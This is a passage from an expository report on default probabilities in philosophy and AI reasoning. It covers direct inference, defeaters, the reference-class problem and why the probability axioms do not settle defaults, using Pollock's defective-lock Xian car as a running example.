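# Default probabilities, the evidence that overrides them, and the choice of a reference class

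## Default probabilities and the evidence that overrides them

A default probability is a number that someone takes from a wide class of cases and applies to a narrower class, or to a single member, when they have nothing better. In *Probable Probabilities*, the philosopher Pollock (2007) invents a Chinese car, the Xian, while asking how people manage to use probabilities when they know so few of them. About 9% of Xians have a defective door lock, so an owner who knows nothing else about the car puts the chance that its lock is defective at 9%.

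The owner can replace this number with a better one after learning more about the car. Much of the theory of default probabilities concerns what makes one number better than another, which philosophers have argued about since the nineteenth century. Insurers set their rates in roughly this way, using the record of some class to which the customer belongs.

### Where the 9% comes from

Pollock starts from four figures. Of the Xians that have power door locks and come from one particular plant, 30% have a defective lock. Of all other Xians, 1% do. The plant turns out 33% of Xians, and 85% of Xians have power locks. To get the overall defect rate one needs the share of Xians with both features, and Pollock finds it by multiplying: 0.33 × 0.85 = 0.28. The overall rate is then an average of the two defect rates, weighted by how many cars fall under each:

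0.30 × 0.28 + 0.01 × 0.72 = 0.084 + 0.0072 ≈ 0.09

In a fleet of 10,000 Xians with these proportions, 2,800 would have power locks and come from the plant, and 840 of those would have bad locks. Another 72 of the remaining 7,200 cars would have bad locks, for a total of 912.

The multiplication is correct only if the two features are statistically independent, meaning that power locks are as common at that plant as elsewhere. The four figures don't guarantee this. If the plant fitted power locks to every car, 33% of Xians would have both features and the overall defect rate would be 10.6%. If every Xian with manual locks came from the plant, only 18% would have both, and the rate would fall to 6.2%. Pollock notes that almost everyone who works with probabilities makes such assumptions, often with an apology. The 9% therefore already depends on a default assumption, but from here on this report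 treats it as if it had been measured directly.

### One car

The frequency of a property in a class is the number of members that have the property divided by the total number of members. The target property is the one whose probability we want, here having a defective lock. The reference class is the class whose frequency we use for that probability. Conditional probability expresses the same idea in probability theory. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that A and B both hold divided by the probability that B holds. The probability of a defective lock given power locks and the plant is 0.084 divided by 0.28, or 0.30.

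If the owner of a particular Xian knows only its make, the reasonable probability that it has a defective lock is 0.09. She then learns from the papers in the glove box that the car came from the plant with the bad record. Before she checks which type of locks it has, the probability is 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.01, or about 0.26. When she sees that it has power locks, the probability rises to 0.30. (If it had manual locks, the probability would have fallen to 0.01.) When a mechanic opens the door panel and finds the lock broken, the probability becomes 1.

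The mechanic's discovery does not change the frequencies. After the visit, 9% of Xians still have defective locks, including 30% of those with power locks from the plant and 1% of the rest. The car with the broken lock was already among the 9%, and the mechanic only identified it. Repairing the lock would reduce the count by one car.

The 9% is a general probability, which relates two properties, being a Xian and having a defective lock, and isn't about any particular car. The owner's changing figure is a single-case probability, which is about one individual, given what someone knows about it. Pollock calls the first kind "indefinite" and the second "definite". He thinks present-day probability theorists commonly overlook the difference, perhaps because the popular subjectivist theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, cannot account for general ones.

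A general probability need not equal the frequency among actual cases. If someone mints a fair coin, tosses it once and melts it down, the frequency of heads is 0 or 1, yet the probability of heads for a toss of that coin was one half. Pollock therefore treats a general probability as a proportion among all physically possible cases, including those that never occur. On this account, the general probability of a defective lock is always relative to a reference class, such as Xians, cars or things with doors.

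### From the class to the car

A car owner deciding whether to trust her locks needs to know the probability that her own car's locks are defective. Direct inference derives a single-case probability for a member of a class from a frequency in that class. In its simplest form, if 9% of Xians have defective locks and her car is a Xian, the probability that its locks are defective is 0.09.

Why should the condition of other people's cars settle what to expect of this one? Hans Reichenbach considered the same complaint in a medical setting in *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*. A physician, going by the statistics on tuberculosis, says that a patient will probably die. The patient's friends reply that they asked about this man, who may be among the few who recover. Reichenbach partly agreed with them, since he held that, strictly, the probability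 belongs only to the class. In a single case, he said, one makes a "posit", a sort of wager. One acts as if the likelier outcome will happen, because doing so every time brings the most successes in the long run. The frequency in the class measures how good the wager is, much as the chance that a debtor will pay determines what a creditor could get today by selling the debt.

Pollock is less strict and allows probabilities for single cases. He takes all the physically possible worlds that fit everything a person knows, and defines the probability of a statement as the proportion of those worlds in which it is true. When the owner reads the papers in the glove box, she can rule out every world in which her car came from another plant, so the probability for her car changes even though the frequencies do not. While she knows only the make, though, Reichenbach and Pollock would both tell her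 to use 0.09.

### Red Xians

We also borrow the rate in one class to estimate the rate in another. Suppose nobody keeps figures on red Xians. The natural estimate of their defect rate is 9%, since paint has no evident connection with locks. Pollock defends this step too. In his example, a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland has a 0.07 probability of an accident within the year. Nobody who learned that the driver's girlfriend is named Martha would expect that figure to change.

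The rate of lock faults among red Xians equals the rate among all Xians exactly when colour and lock faults are independent among Xians. Applying the 9% to red Xians therefore assumes independence, which is the kind of assumption used to derive the 9%. Pollock had met many people who were willing to assume independence but objected to applying a wide class's rate to a narrower one. These positions are inconsistent because the two assumptions are mathematically equivalent.

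Suppose an inspector examines every red Xian and finds that 2% have defective locks. (Pollock's example has no red cars, and the 2% is invented for illustration.) This finding overrides the 9% default for red Xians, so someone who knows only that a car is a red Xian should now put the chance of a defective lock at 0.02. A full count of a narrow class is definitive evidence, meaning that it settles the question for the class, as the mechanic's inspection does for the single car. Inspecting thirty red Xians would also provide evidence, but it would leave room for doubt about the rest.

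The rate among all Xians is still 9%. If one Xian in ten is red, the other nine-tenths must have a defect rate of about 9.8% to keep the overall rate at 9%. So the estimate for blue Xians rises slightly from the 9% it would have been before the count, although nobody has inspected a blue car.

### Losing a conclusion without losing a premise

In most systems of logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. If every Xian has four doors and this car is a Xian, then this car has four doors, and learning its colour or owner doesn't change that. Logicians call this property monotonicity. An inference is non-monotonic if new information can lead us to withdraw its conclusion while keeping every original premise (*Non-monotonic inference*, Encyclopedia of Language and Linguistics, 2005). *Non-monotonic Logic* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes people who reason this way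 as drawing conclusions "defeasibly", meaning that they reserve the right to retract them.

Direct inference is non-monotonic, which means that new evidence can overturn a conclusion without making any premise false. The owner inferred a probability of 0.09 from the premises that her car is a Xian and that 9% of Xians have defective locks. Both premises are still true after the mechanic has finished, but her conclusion no longer stands. A broken lock does not count against the 9% figure, whereas a Xian with two doors would disprove the premise that all Xians have four.

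The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a person infers that X is a B because X is an A and most As are Bs, then withdraws the inference on learning that X is an exceptional A. The owner's conclusion is a number rather than a plain statement about X, and another number can replace it, as 0.30 replaced 0.09, before anyone knows the state of the lock. Information that cancels a default is called a defeater, whether it supports a different value or only shows that the premises no longer support the conclusion.

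### Which class?

So far, each of the owner's classes has contained the next: Xians, Xians from the plant, and Xians from the plant with power locks. At each step she used the figure from the smaller class, a preference that has good arguments behind it but also some awkward limits. Now suppose that her car also turns out to be red, and no mechanic has seen it yet. She has two correct figures, 30% from one class and 2% from another, but neither class contains the other, and the inspector kept no record of where the red cars came from.

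This is the reference-class problem. The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn traced it to the fact that any individual has endlessly many properties. Each property puts the individual into a further class, so that it belongs, as he wrote in *The Logic of Chance*, to "an indefinite number of different classes of things". His example was a certain John Smith, who is thirty years old, lives in India and has cancer. Will he survive the coming year? Venn supplied some figures for the sake of argument:

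| Class to which John Smith belongs | Survive another year | Die within the year |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged thirty | 98 in 100 | 2% |
| Residents of India | 90 in 100 | 10% |
| Men with cancer | 20 in 100 | 80% |

Smith is also an animal, and Venn guessed that 99 animals in 100 die within a year. Nobody would use that figure for a man, but it is a frequency in a class to which Smith belongs, so the bare form of direct inference applies to it as well as to any other. Examining Smith more closely only confirms that he belongs to all these classes. Venn wrote that "there are no logical grounds of decision" for choosing among them, and the choice has to rest on considerations outside the bare description of Smith.

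Venn explained why ordinary logic avoids this difficulty. If some residents of India live to fifty, nothing follows about whether Smith will live another twenty years, but if no man with his kind of cancer lives five years, it follows that he will not. Further true statements like these may add nothing, but they can never lead to opposite conclusions about him. Proportions, by contrast, all bear on Smith to some degree, and someone who relies on the figure for thirty-year-olds will confidently expect him to survive a year that someone who relies on the figure for cancer expects him not to survive.

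Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, wrote that a single event "belongs to many classes". His example was a man of forty with tuberculosis. One could estimate the man's chance of dying from the records of men of forty or from the records of people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach thought it obvious that one should use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here is men of forty who have tuberculosis. He accepted that the right figure therefore depends partly on how much people have found out. Two physicians with different records can give the same patient different odds without either being wrong.

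## Why the probability axioms cannot express the default

Before the owner of the red Xian can choose between two classes, she needs a way to infer the rate in part of a class from the rate in the whole class. The probability axioms don't supply one. They are that a probability lies between 0 and 1, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probability that either of two incompatible things holds is the sum of their probabilities. Together with the definition of conditional probability, they determine how a set of probabilities must fit together, but rarely the value of a probability that nobody has measured.

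### What follows from the 9%

Let A stand for having a defective lock, B for being a Xian and C for being red. The owner knows P(A | B) = r, the share of Xians with defective locks. Suppose she also knows P(C | B) = c, the share of Xians that are red. She wants P(A | B and C), the share of red Xians with defective locks. This equals the share of Xians that are red and have defective locks, divided by c.

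The share that is both red and defective cannot be larger than r or larger than c, because those cars belong to both groups. It also has a minimum. If r and c add up to more than 1, the two groups are too big to keep apart and must have at least r + c − 1 in common. (Pollock gives the case of two propositions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. The probability that both hold can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6.) Dividing these limits by c gives the range for the red cars:

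max(0, (r − 1 + c)/c) ≤ P(A | B and C) ≤ min(1, r/c)

Gilio, in *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P*, gives the same limits and cites a proof that they are exact, so every number between them is consistent with r and c. With r = 0.09, the range depends heavily on the size of the narrower class:

| Share of Xians in the narrower class (c) | Lowest possible defect rate | Highest possible defect rate |
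|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.095 |

If 900 of the 10,000 Xians in a fleet have bad locks, the probability axioms don't determine how many of the red ones do. If 500 cars are red, anywhere from none to all of them could have bad locks. If 9,500 are red, between 400 and 900 of them must have bad locks, because the other 500 cars can account for at most 500 of the 900.

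The upper limit stays at 1 until the narrower class holds more than 9% of all Xians, and the lower limit stays at 0 until it holds more than 91%. Most of the classes that interest an owner, such as red Xians with power locks from one plant, are small, and the axioms constrain the probability least for small classes. The default value of 0.09 always lies within the range, but so do many other values, and the axioms give no reason to prefer it.

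The same thing happens with other inferences that people make without a second thought. If 91% of Xians have sound locks, it does not follow that a car with a bad lock is probably some other make. In *Probabilistic Weak Contraposition*, Castronovo, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2026) work out what does follow once we also know how common bad locks are among all cars. If 10% of all cars have bad locks, at least 11% of the cars with bad locks are other makes. If 5% do, the lower limit is zero.

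### An axiom of irrelevance

Since the axioms do not determine the number, one might add an axiom that extra conditions never change a probability, so that P(A | B and C) = P(A | B) for every A, B and C.

This fails when C is A. The rate of defective locks among Xians with defective locks is 1, so the new axiom would make the rate among all Xians 1. If C is "not A", the axiom would make that rate 0. The axiom is consistent only if every probability is 0 or 1, which would make defaults unnecessary.

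Banning A and its negation from the condition doesn't solve the problem. If 1,000 of the 10,000 Xians are red and 90 of those have defective locks, then 1,810 Xians are red or have a defective lock (or both). This class includes all 900 cars with defective locks, so its defect rate is about 50%. Any condition that covers all the defective cars but leaves out some of the sound ones will raise the rate.

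A more careful axiom would name the properties it covers, such as colour, but it would then be an ordinary claim about cars and could be false. Once the inspector counts the red Xians and finds 2%, the count contradicts the axiom, leaving the owner with inconsistent premises instead of a better estimate. *Non-Monotonicity in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Grosof 2013, written in 1986) describes this problem in computer programs of the time, such as PROSPECTOR, which gave advice on mineral exploration. Their designers built in so many independence assumptions that these often conflicted with each other or with known figures. Grosof wanted programs to make the same assumptions by default and drop them when they conflicted with the data.

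The default is that the rate for red Xians is 9% unless people know something to the contrary. A probability distribution cannot express this "unless". It assigns a probability to every combination of the properties in question, and it contains exactly one number for red Xians. That number is the same whether somebody counted the red cars and found 9% or merely assumed it, so the distribution does not record whether the 9% is a finding or a default.

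Logics without numbers have this difficulty too. The usual rules for reasoning with defaults do not derive "red birds fly" from "birds fly", because red birds might be exceptional. *Plausibility Measures* (2013) discusses this as the "irrelevance problem" and describes attempts to solve it by adding default assumptions of irrelevance.

### Two meanings of "non-monotonic"

Many people who work with probabilities would reply that probabilities are already non-monotonic. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, counts this among their merits. "Tim can fly" is implausible at first, becomes more plausible once we learn that Tim is a bird, and becomes less plausible once we learn that he is sick. The owner's figure for her car rose and fell in the same way.

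But nobody withdraws a probability in this process. The distribution gives a rate of 0.09 among all Xians and 0.26 among Xians from the bad plant, both before and after she opens the glove box. She has only moved from one conditional probability to the other. Teng (2013), in *Sequential Thresholds*, classes such methods as monotonic because the new figure has a different condition and so leaves the old calculation valid. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Non-Monotonic Inference*, likewise describes this kind of updating as "strictly deductive".

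Grosof extends the logician's definition of "monotonic" to probabilities by treating a statement such as "P(A | B) = 0.09" as an ordinary sentence that is either true or false. Let T(K) be the set of all conclusions that a method draws from a set K of such sentences. The method is monotonic if T(K₁) is a subset of T(K₂) whenever K₁ is a subset of K₂. Otherwise it is non-monotonic.

By this test, reasoning from the axioms alone is monotonic. Grosof's example is a man named Igor, who has more than three drinks on 30% of occasions. When he does, he gets into a bar fight with probability 0.6, so the overall probability of a fight is at least 0.18. If we also learn that he fights with probability 0.2 when he drinks less, the overall probability is exactly 0.32. The new conclusion is stronger, but the old one is still true.

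His example of a default has the same form as the red Xians example. Of the cars made by the fictional Neptune Corporation, 10% break down within their first 1,000 miles. People would presume the same rate for one of its models, the Triton, but would drop that presumption if they learned that the rate for Tritons is 5%. Under the axioms alone, further premises can only narrow the range of possible values. A default picks a single value in that range, and later evidence may show that the true value is different.

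Conditioning on evidence also cannot add a missing possibility, because it only removes the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescales the rest. Gelfond and Rushton illustrate this in *Nonmonotonicity of Probabilistic Reasoning* with a robot that tries to move from one place to another. They use P-log, a programming language that combines default rules with probabilities. Under the first rule, the robot arrives unless it is faulty. Since nothing suggests a fault, the program has one possible world, in which the robot arrives, and the probability that it stays where it was is 0. They add a second rule, that a faulty robot's moves succeed with probability 0.8, and the probability that it stays is still 0. When they add the fact that the robot is faulty, the program has two possible worlds, and the probability that it stays becomes 0.2. Conditioning could not have produced this result,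 because it leaves any possibility with probability 0 at 0.

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them by conditioning, can answer that the programmers should have allowed for a fault from the start. If they give a fault a 1% chance, the robot stays put with probability 0.002, and conditioning on the fault raises this to 0.2. This is correct, so the example counts only against the distribution they began with. But the programmers must then think of faults beforehand and assign them a probability. If their vocabulary had no term for faults, there would be no proposition to condition on. Baral, Gelfond and Rushton (2008), in *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets*, also allow updates that introduce new terms or new default rules. They prove that their method agrees with ordinary conditioning in the special case where an observation only eliminates possible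 worlds.

### Rules with probability 1

Another option is to treat the default as a certainty, writing "birds fly" as P(flies | bird) = 1. This rules out exceptions with positive probability. If penguins make up any positive share of birds, the formula for the range, with r = 1, puts both limits at 1, so a penguin is certain to fly. To allow for flightless penguins, we have to give penguins probability 0 among birds. But then the usual definition of conditional probability makes P(flies | penguin) equal to 0/0, which is undefined.

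The philosopher Karl Popper avoided the division by making conditional probability basic. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) lists his axioms, one of which relates the probabilities by multiplication:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | A and C)

Let C be "is a bird", A "is a penguin" and B "flies". If penguins have probability 0 among birds, the equation becomes 0 = 0 × P(flies | penguin), which is true for any value of P(flies | penguin). That value can therefore be 0 even though P(flies | bird) is 1. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) notes that functions satisfying these axioms exist for every set of possible outcomes, finite or infinite, so the axioms are consistent.

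Gilio also starts from conditional probabilities. He finds no clear reason for the common convention that sets P(A | B) to 1 whenever B has probability 0. Under that convention, if being a penguin had probability 0, a penguin would be certain to fly and also certain not to. Castronovo and colleagues work in the same tradition, reading "A normally C" as P(C | A) = 1 and its denial as P(C | A) < 1.

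Basic conditional probabilities allow exceptions, but they don't fit measured frequencies well. Penguins make up a nonzero share of the world's birds, and 9% of Xians are exceptions to the rule that a Xian has sound locks. (A related approach, discussed later, lets the probability approach 1 without reaching it.) Basic conditional probabilities also don't supply the default. If a subclass has probability 0 within the wider class, Popper's axioms allow its rate to take any value, however far from the wider class's rate.

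### A prior that covers everything

*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that none of these special logics was necessary. Cheeseman thought researchers in artificial intelligence had been inventing new ways to handle uncertainty mostly because they mistook probabilities for frequencies. He concluded that "probability is all that is needed" and proposed replacing "all birds fly unless proved otherwise" with "most birds fly", to be weighed along with any other evidence about the particular bird.

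Cheeseman defined probability as a measure of belief in a proposition given particular evidence, so the probability that a red Xian has a bad lock is always relative to a body of evidence. Suppose the owner has a complete prior, meaning a distribution that she settles before any evidence arrives and that covers every relevant proposition, including what an inspector might report. It can give a red Xian a 0.09 probability of a bad lock given only the overall rate, and 0.02 given the overall rate and the inspector's count. She uses whichever number matches the evidence she has, and she never retracts anything.

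This is a good answer to the complaint that a distribution cannot represent what is unknown. The default is the probability conditional on the overall rate alone, and the absence of any further condition represents her ignorance about red cars.

Cheeseman accepted that the known figures usually leave most of a distribution undetermined, and he filled the gaps by assuming conditional independence or, more generally, maximum entropy. The maximum entropy rule selects the distribution that spreads the probability most evenly while still fitting the known figures. If we know that a die is loaded but not which face it favours, the rule gives a six a probability of 1/6, as it would for a fair die. With the loaded die, though, we expect to revise that figure after seeing some throws. For red Xians, the rule gives the 0.09 she uses.

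Grosof classes maximum entropy itself as a non-monotonic method. It uses a set of known figures to select a single distribution, and adding a figure can change the selection. If the inspector's 2% is among the known figures, the method no longer yields the 9% for red Xians or the conclusion that colour has nothing to do with lock faults. The default now comes from the choice of a prior, and it still doesn't follow from the axioms.

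Cheeseman also relied on the physicist R. T. Cox's theorem that degrees of plausibility must obey the axioms of probability if they are real numbers and meet a few reasonable conditions. Peharz uses the same theorem to argue for probability today. The theorem is a strong argument against competing ways of combining numbers, but it doesn't determine the rate for red Xians, because someone who gives them a 20% rate can satisfy Cox's conditions just as well as someone who gives them 9%.

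### Too many numbers

Pollock objected that nobody could have a complete prior. Three propositions can be true or false in eight combinations, and since the eight probabilities add up to 1, one has to specify seven of them. For n propositions there are 2ⁿ combinations. With 300 propositions, which Pollock considered far too few to describe many real problems, there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ to 10⁸⁵ elementary particles in the universe.

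Pollock's example is a table with 300 numbered blocks, half of them greasy. Each block has a button, and pushing it costs two dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. The arm always removes a dry block but removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time, and each block removed earns 100 dollars. The player has 300 turns and can pay a dollar between pushes to look at the table. Most people quickly see that the best plan is to push every button once and never look. Pollock found that most existing planning programs could not even represent the problem. A complete distribution needs more than 2³⁰⁰ probabilities, because each block needs a separate probability of being removed for every possible set of blocks still on the table.

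Independence assumptions can greatly reduce the count. If 300 propositions were all independent of one another, 300 numbers would be enough. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which propositions depend directly on which, handle partial dependence. One can write any distribution as the probability of the first proposition, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. The full product doesn't reduce the count, since its last factor alone needs 2²⁹⁹ numbers. A network reduces it by conditioning each proposition only on the few earlier ones it depends on directly. If no proposition depends directly on more than three others, each needs at most eight numbers, so 2,400 are enough for all 300.

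Pollock's Xian example works on the same principle. It involves three properties (power locks, the plant and lock faults), so a complete distribution needs seven numbers, but Pollock gave only four. Assuming that the plant and power locks are independent supplies one of the missing three. Assuming that the 1% defect rate applies to each of the three other combinations of plant and lock type supplies the remaining two.

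Pollock thought that networks would not help with the greasy blocks, because none of the 2³⁰⁰ probabilities follows from the others. This seems a little too strong. If the other blocks on the table make no difference to the one the arm is reaching for, the probability of removing it on the first push is the same for every set, so a single number is enough. Presumably that is how people solve the problem so quickly. But they assume by default, without being told, that the other blocks make no difference. This supports Pollock's larger point that people produce probabilities as they need them, using some kind of inference that goes beyond the axioms.

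A Bayesian can also reply that a prior doesn't have to be a list of numbers. Maximum entropy can describe an immense distribution in one sentence, and a computer could calculate each number on request, though this may be very slow. Peharz, who favours probability as a core language for reasoning, calls the calculation a "computational nightmare" in general. Inference is NP-hard in almost all probabilistic models, so no known method is fast in every case. Peharz studies models whose restricted structure keeps exact calculation fast.

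Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, concedes that someone with a complete distribution would, in principle, need only deductive rules. He objects that people don't reason this way. An engineer designing a tool takes the strength of its material as given and reasons from it, even though the figure could be wrong.

### How much a distribution can hold

Two owners can accept the axioms, the overall rate of 9% and the fact that one Xian in ten is red, and still disagree about red Xians. One expects 9% of red Xians to have bad locks. The other has heard a rumour about the paint shop and expects 20%, which leaves about 7.8% for the other colours. Neither has made a mathematical mistake. If the rumour is baseless, most of us would say the second owner should go back to 9%, but the axioms don't require this.

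The claim that the probability axioms cannot express the default is therefore true in a limited sense. The axioms and the known frequencies do not imply the default, and an added axiom that made every extra condition irrelevant would contradict them. But a single prior can contain both the default and the probability that replaces it, as long as the person who holds the prior foresaw the evidence. She still has no rule for choosing this prior over the many others that fit the same frequencies.

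Grosof proposed to state such a rule separately, as an instruction to assume conditional independence unless the known figures rule it out. He left open which independence assumptions to make, and his early results suggested that making them indiscriminately was often a bad idea.

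## How a default probability is withdrawn

Pollock offers the kind of rule that Grosof was looking for. It lets us assume that an extra property makes no difference until we learn something that counts against the assumption, and it specifies what counts. He derives the rule from one principle of reasoning and a fact about the sizes of sets.

### From most cases to this one

The statistical syllogism is the principle that if more than half of Gs are Fs and c is a G, we have a reason to believe that c is an F. The reason gets stronger as the share of Gs that are Fs rises. Pollock also requires F to be "projectible" with respect to G, which is meant to exclude artificial properties. In his example, someone reads in the newspaper that the President is visiting Guatemala. Most reports of this kind in newspapers of this kind are true, so the reader has a reason to believe this one.

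More information can remove the reason a default probability gives us to believe something. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Pollock (1986) imagines reading a theorem in chapter 5 of a textbook by an eminent topologist. Theorems in such books are very probably true. Then a review reports a subtle error early in chapter 5 that affects many of the theorems after it. Textbook theorems in general are still very probably true, but theorems in a chapter with an early error are less reliable. In general, suppose c is both a G and an H. If Fs are less common among things that are both than among Gs as a whole, we can no longer argue from "c is a G" to "c is an F". If Fs are still common among things that are both, we can argue from "c is both a G and an H" instead, though this reason is slightly weaker.

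The statistical syllogism supports an outright belief, but the owner of the Xian wanted a probability. Since 91% of Xians have sound locks, the syllogism would let her believe that hers does too. The same reasoning would apply to every car in a fleet of 10,000, though she knows that about 900 of them have bad locks. Pollock discusses this problem using a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. We have an equally good reason to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but these beliefs together contradict the fact that one ticket will win. He concludes that the reasons cancel each other, which he calls collective defeat, and that we should not believe of any ticket that it will lose. By the same argument, the owner should keep her probability of 0.09 that her car has bad locks. The statistical syllogism still matters to her because it can support beliefs about the probabilities themselves.

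### Why a narrow class inherits the wider figure

Pollock calls the step from all Xians to red Xians "nonclassical direct inference". If P(A | B) = r, we should expect P(A | B and C) to be r as well, unless we have a reason not to.

Ordinary direct inference, from a class to an individual, then follows as a special case. Pollock treats the owner's car as a very narrow class: all the physically possible versions of this car that fit everything she knows. Nobody could collect statistics on this class, but every version in it is a Xian, so it inherits the 9% from the class of Xians.

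His argument for letting narrow classes inherit probabilities from broader ones starts with a set of ten million objects, from which someone is about to select a subset. The subset could have any number of members up to ten million. But if every subset has the same chance of being selected, it will almost certainly have about five million members, because far more subsets are roughly that size than any other. 99% of all subsets have a size within about 0.08% of five million.

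Frequencies cluster in the same way. If 900 cars (9%) in a fleet of 10,000 Xians have bad locks, then about 98% of all possible selections of 1,000 cars have a rate of bad locks between 7% and 11%. With a million Xians and selections of 100,000, about 98% of the selections have a rate between 8.8% and 9.2%. As the fleet grows, almost all selections of a tenth of the cars have a rate arbitrarily close to 9%.

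Defect rates cluster less tightly in small classes. No class of ten cars can have a defect rate of 9%, and about 39% of the possible selections of ten contain no bad locks. Pollock avoids this difficulty because his general probabilities concern all physically possible Xians, and there are infinitely many of those. He assumes that proportions in infinite sets obey the same algebra as proportions in finite ones, and proves that a subclass has probability 1 of matching its parent class to any chosen degree of accuracy. Practically all subclasses of Xians have a defect rate of 9%, and red Xians are a subclass of Xians, so the statistical syllogism gives us a reason to believe that their rate is 9%.

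Exceptions are possible even at probability 1. A randomly chosen real number is irrational with probability 1, yet there are infinitely many rational numbers. Red Xians might be a similar exception.

Some critics suspect that the proof tacitly assumes all subsets are equally likely. In *Probabilities for AI*, Pollock (2009) replies that he has given the proof and asks where the gap is. The proof doesn't make that assumption, because it only counts the subsets of each kind. Likelihood matters only when someone applies the result to red Xians as if they were a typical subset.

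### What each piece of news does

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the premises don't support the conclusion in this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates undercutting with an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Something looks red, so we presume it is red, until we learn that all the light around it is red. Its appearance is then no longer evidence that it is red, though the lighting gives us no reason to think it is some other colour.

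The inspector's count of the red Xians is a rebutting defeater, because it shows that their rate is not 9%.

A frequency for a class in between works differently. Suppose nobody has figures for Xians with power locks that the bad plant built on a Tuesday. This class lies inside the class of all Xians, with a rate of 9%, and also inside the class of Xians with power locks from that plant, with a rate of 30%. It could inherit either figure. Pollock's rule of subproperty defeat selects the 30%:

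If C lies inside B and we know that P(A | B) = r, we can infer by default that P(A | C) = r. But if we learn that C also lies inside D, a subset of B for which P(A | D) = s, and s differs from r, we can no longer make that inference. We should expect P(A | C) = s instead.

The counting argument also supports this rule. Most subsets of the whole fleet have a rate near 9%, but most subsets of the plant's power-lock cars have a rate near 30%, and the Tuesday cars are one of those subsets. Using 9% for the Tuesday cars would ignore that they are power-lock cars from this plant.

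Pollock counts subproperty defeaters as undercutting, and undercutting works in only one direction. The 30% removes the support that the 9% gave, while the 9% has no effect on the inference from the plant's cars. If the two figures were only rivals, each would count against the other, and collective defeat would leave the owner with no number.

Pollock's illustration of the rule contains a mistake. Suppose that 15% of vertebrates are more than a year old and 80% are fish. If age and being a fish are independent, 12% of vertebrates are fish more than a year old. He then adds that 20% of aquatic animals are more than a year old. Since fish are aquatic, he replaces the 15% with 20% and gets 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. But if only 15% of vertebrates are more than a year old, 16% of them cannot be fish of that age. The rule also requires the intermediate class to contain only vertebrates, and many aquatic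 animals are invertebrates. If instead 10% of aquatic vertebrates are more than a year old, the example works and the answer is 8%. A default probability must be one of the values that the probability axioms allow, so it is worth checking the result against them.

After the mechanic's inspection, the owner no longer needs a reference class, because every possible version of the car that fits what the owner now knows has a broken lock.

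Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* describes a company whose urns contain balls, 51% of them red. A particular ball is in an urn of exactly 100, so the probability that it is red is 0.51. Someone then examines the urn under unusual lighting that shows only which balls are white, and counts 49 white ones, so at most 51 of the 100 can be red. Under Pollock's 1990 rules, and Kyburg's, the probability stays at 0.51 because the inspection produced no conflicting figure. But 0.51 is now the highest value the probability could have, and it is correct only if we are sure that all the other balls are red.

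Thorn concludes that we should withdraw the default even though no new number replaces it. His test compares the narrower class with an anonymous subset of the same size. If we know more about how common the property is in the narrower class than we would about the anonymous subset, the default no longer applies. This seems right for the urn, and it shows that better figures are not the only defeaters.

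### Cars that somebody picked out

Suppose the owner learns that a salesman chose her car after testing the locks of every Xian on the lot. He may have wanted to please her or to get rid of a bad car. She doesn't know which, and she has no figures for cars chosen this way, but the 9% is no longer a good guide to her car. This is a clear case of undercutting. Pollock gives a similar case for generalizations. If we learn that a sample was not random, we have no new reason to think the generalization is false, but the sample no longer supports it.

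People rarely choose cars at random, so direct inference cannot require a literally random choice. Isaac Levi came close to requiring one, allowing direct inference only when the case came from a process that produces different results with particular chances. Thorn thinks this is too strict, and most insurance rates would not meet the requirement. On his view, we may assume that the individual is as likely to have the property as a randomly drawn member of the class, as long as we know nothing that sets the individual apart in a relevant way. A buyer who chose her Xian for its colour did not choose at random, but she can still use the probability of 0.09 unless colour is related to locks.

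### The girlfriend called Martha

An irrelevant detail doesn't change the probability, but it changes what supports it. When we learn that the young Maryland driver has a girlfriend called Martha, we can place him in a narrower class that nobody has studied, and we assume by default that the accident rate for that class is also 0.07. If a survey of men with girlfriends called Martha found a rate of 0.05, we would withdraw that default.

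Less direct evidence could also remove the default probability. Anyone whose girlfriend is called Martha has a girlfriend. If insurers knew that young Maryland men with girlfriends had an accident rate of 0.06 (an invented figure), the class with girlfriends called Martha would inherit that rate by subproperty defeat. The name would still be irrelevant, but the sentence mentioning it would be useful because it implies that the man has a girlfriend.

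An irrelevant detail can also stop a relevant one from overriding a default probability. In another of Pollock's examples, 98% of people with a certain enzyme in their blood have a disease called Roderick's syndrome, as do 98% of redheads with the enzyme. Among people with the enzyme who are having radiation therapy, only 32% have the disease. Jerome has the enzyme and red hair, and is having radiation therapy. The 32% figure defeats the inference that he has the disease because he has the enzyme. It does not defeat the inference based on his having both the enzyme and red hair, because radiation patients are not a subclass of redheads. Jerome would therefore still be diagnosed with the disease because of his red hair, while the diagnosis would be withdrawn for everyone else having the therapy.

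Pollock first dealt with this by adding a special kind of defeater, but later found that he didn't need it. Since hair colour makes no difference among people with the enzyme, his formula for overlapping classes gives a default of 32% for redheads with the enzyme who are having radiation therapy. That class lies inside the class of redheads with the enzyme, so ordinary subproperty defeat removes the 98%.

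### Grey buildings

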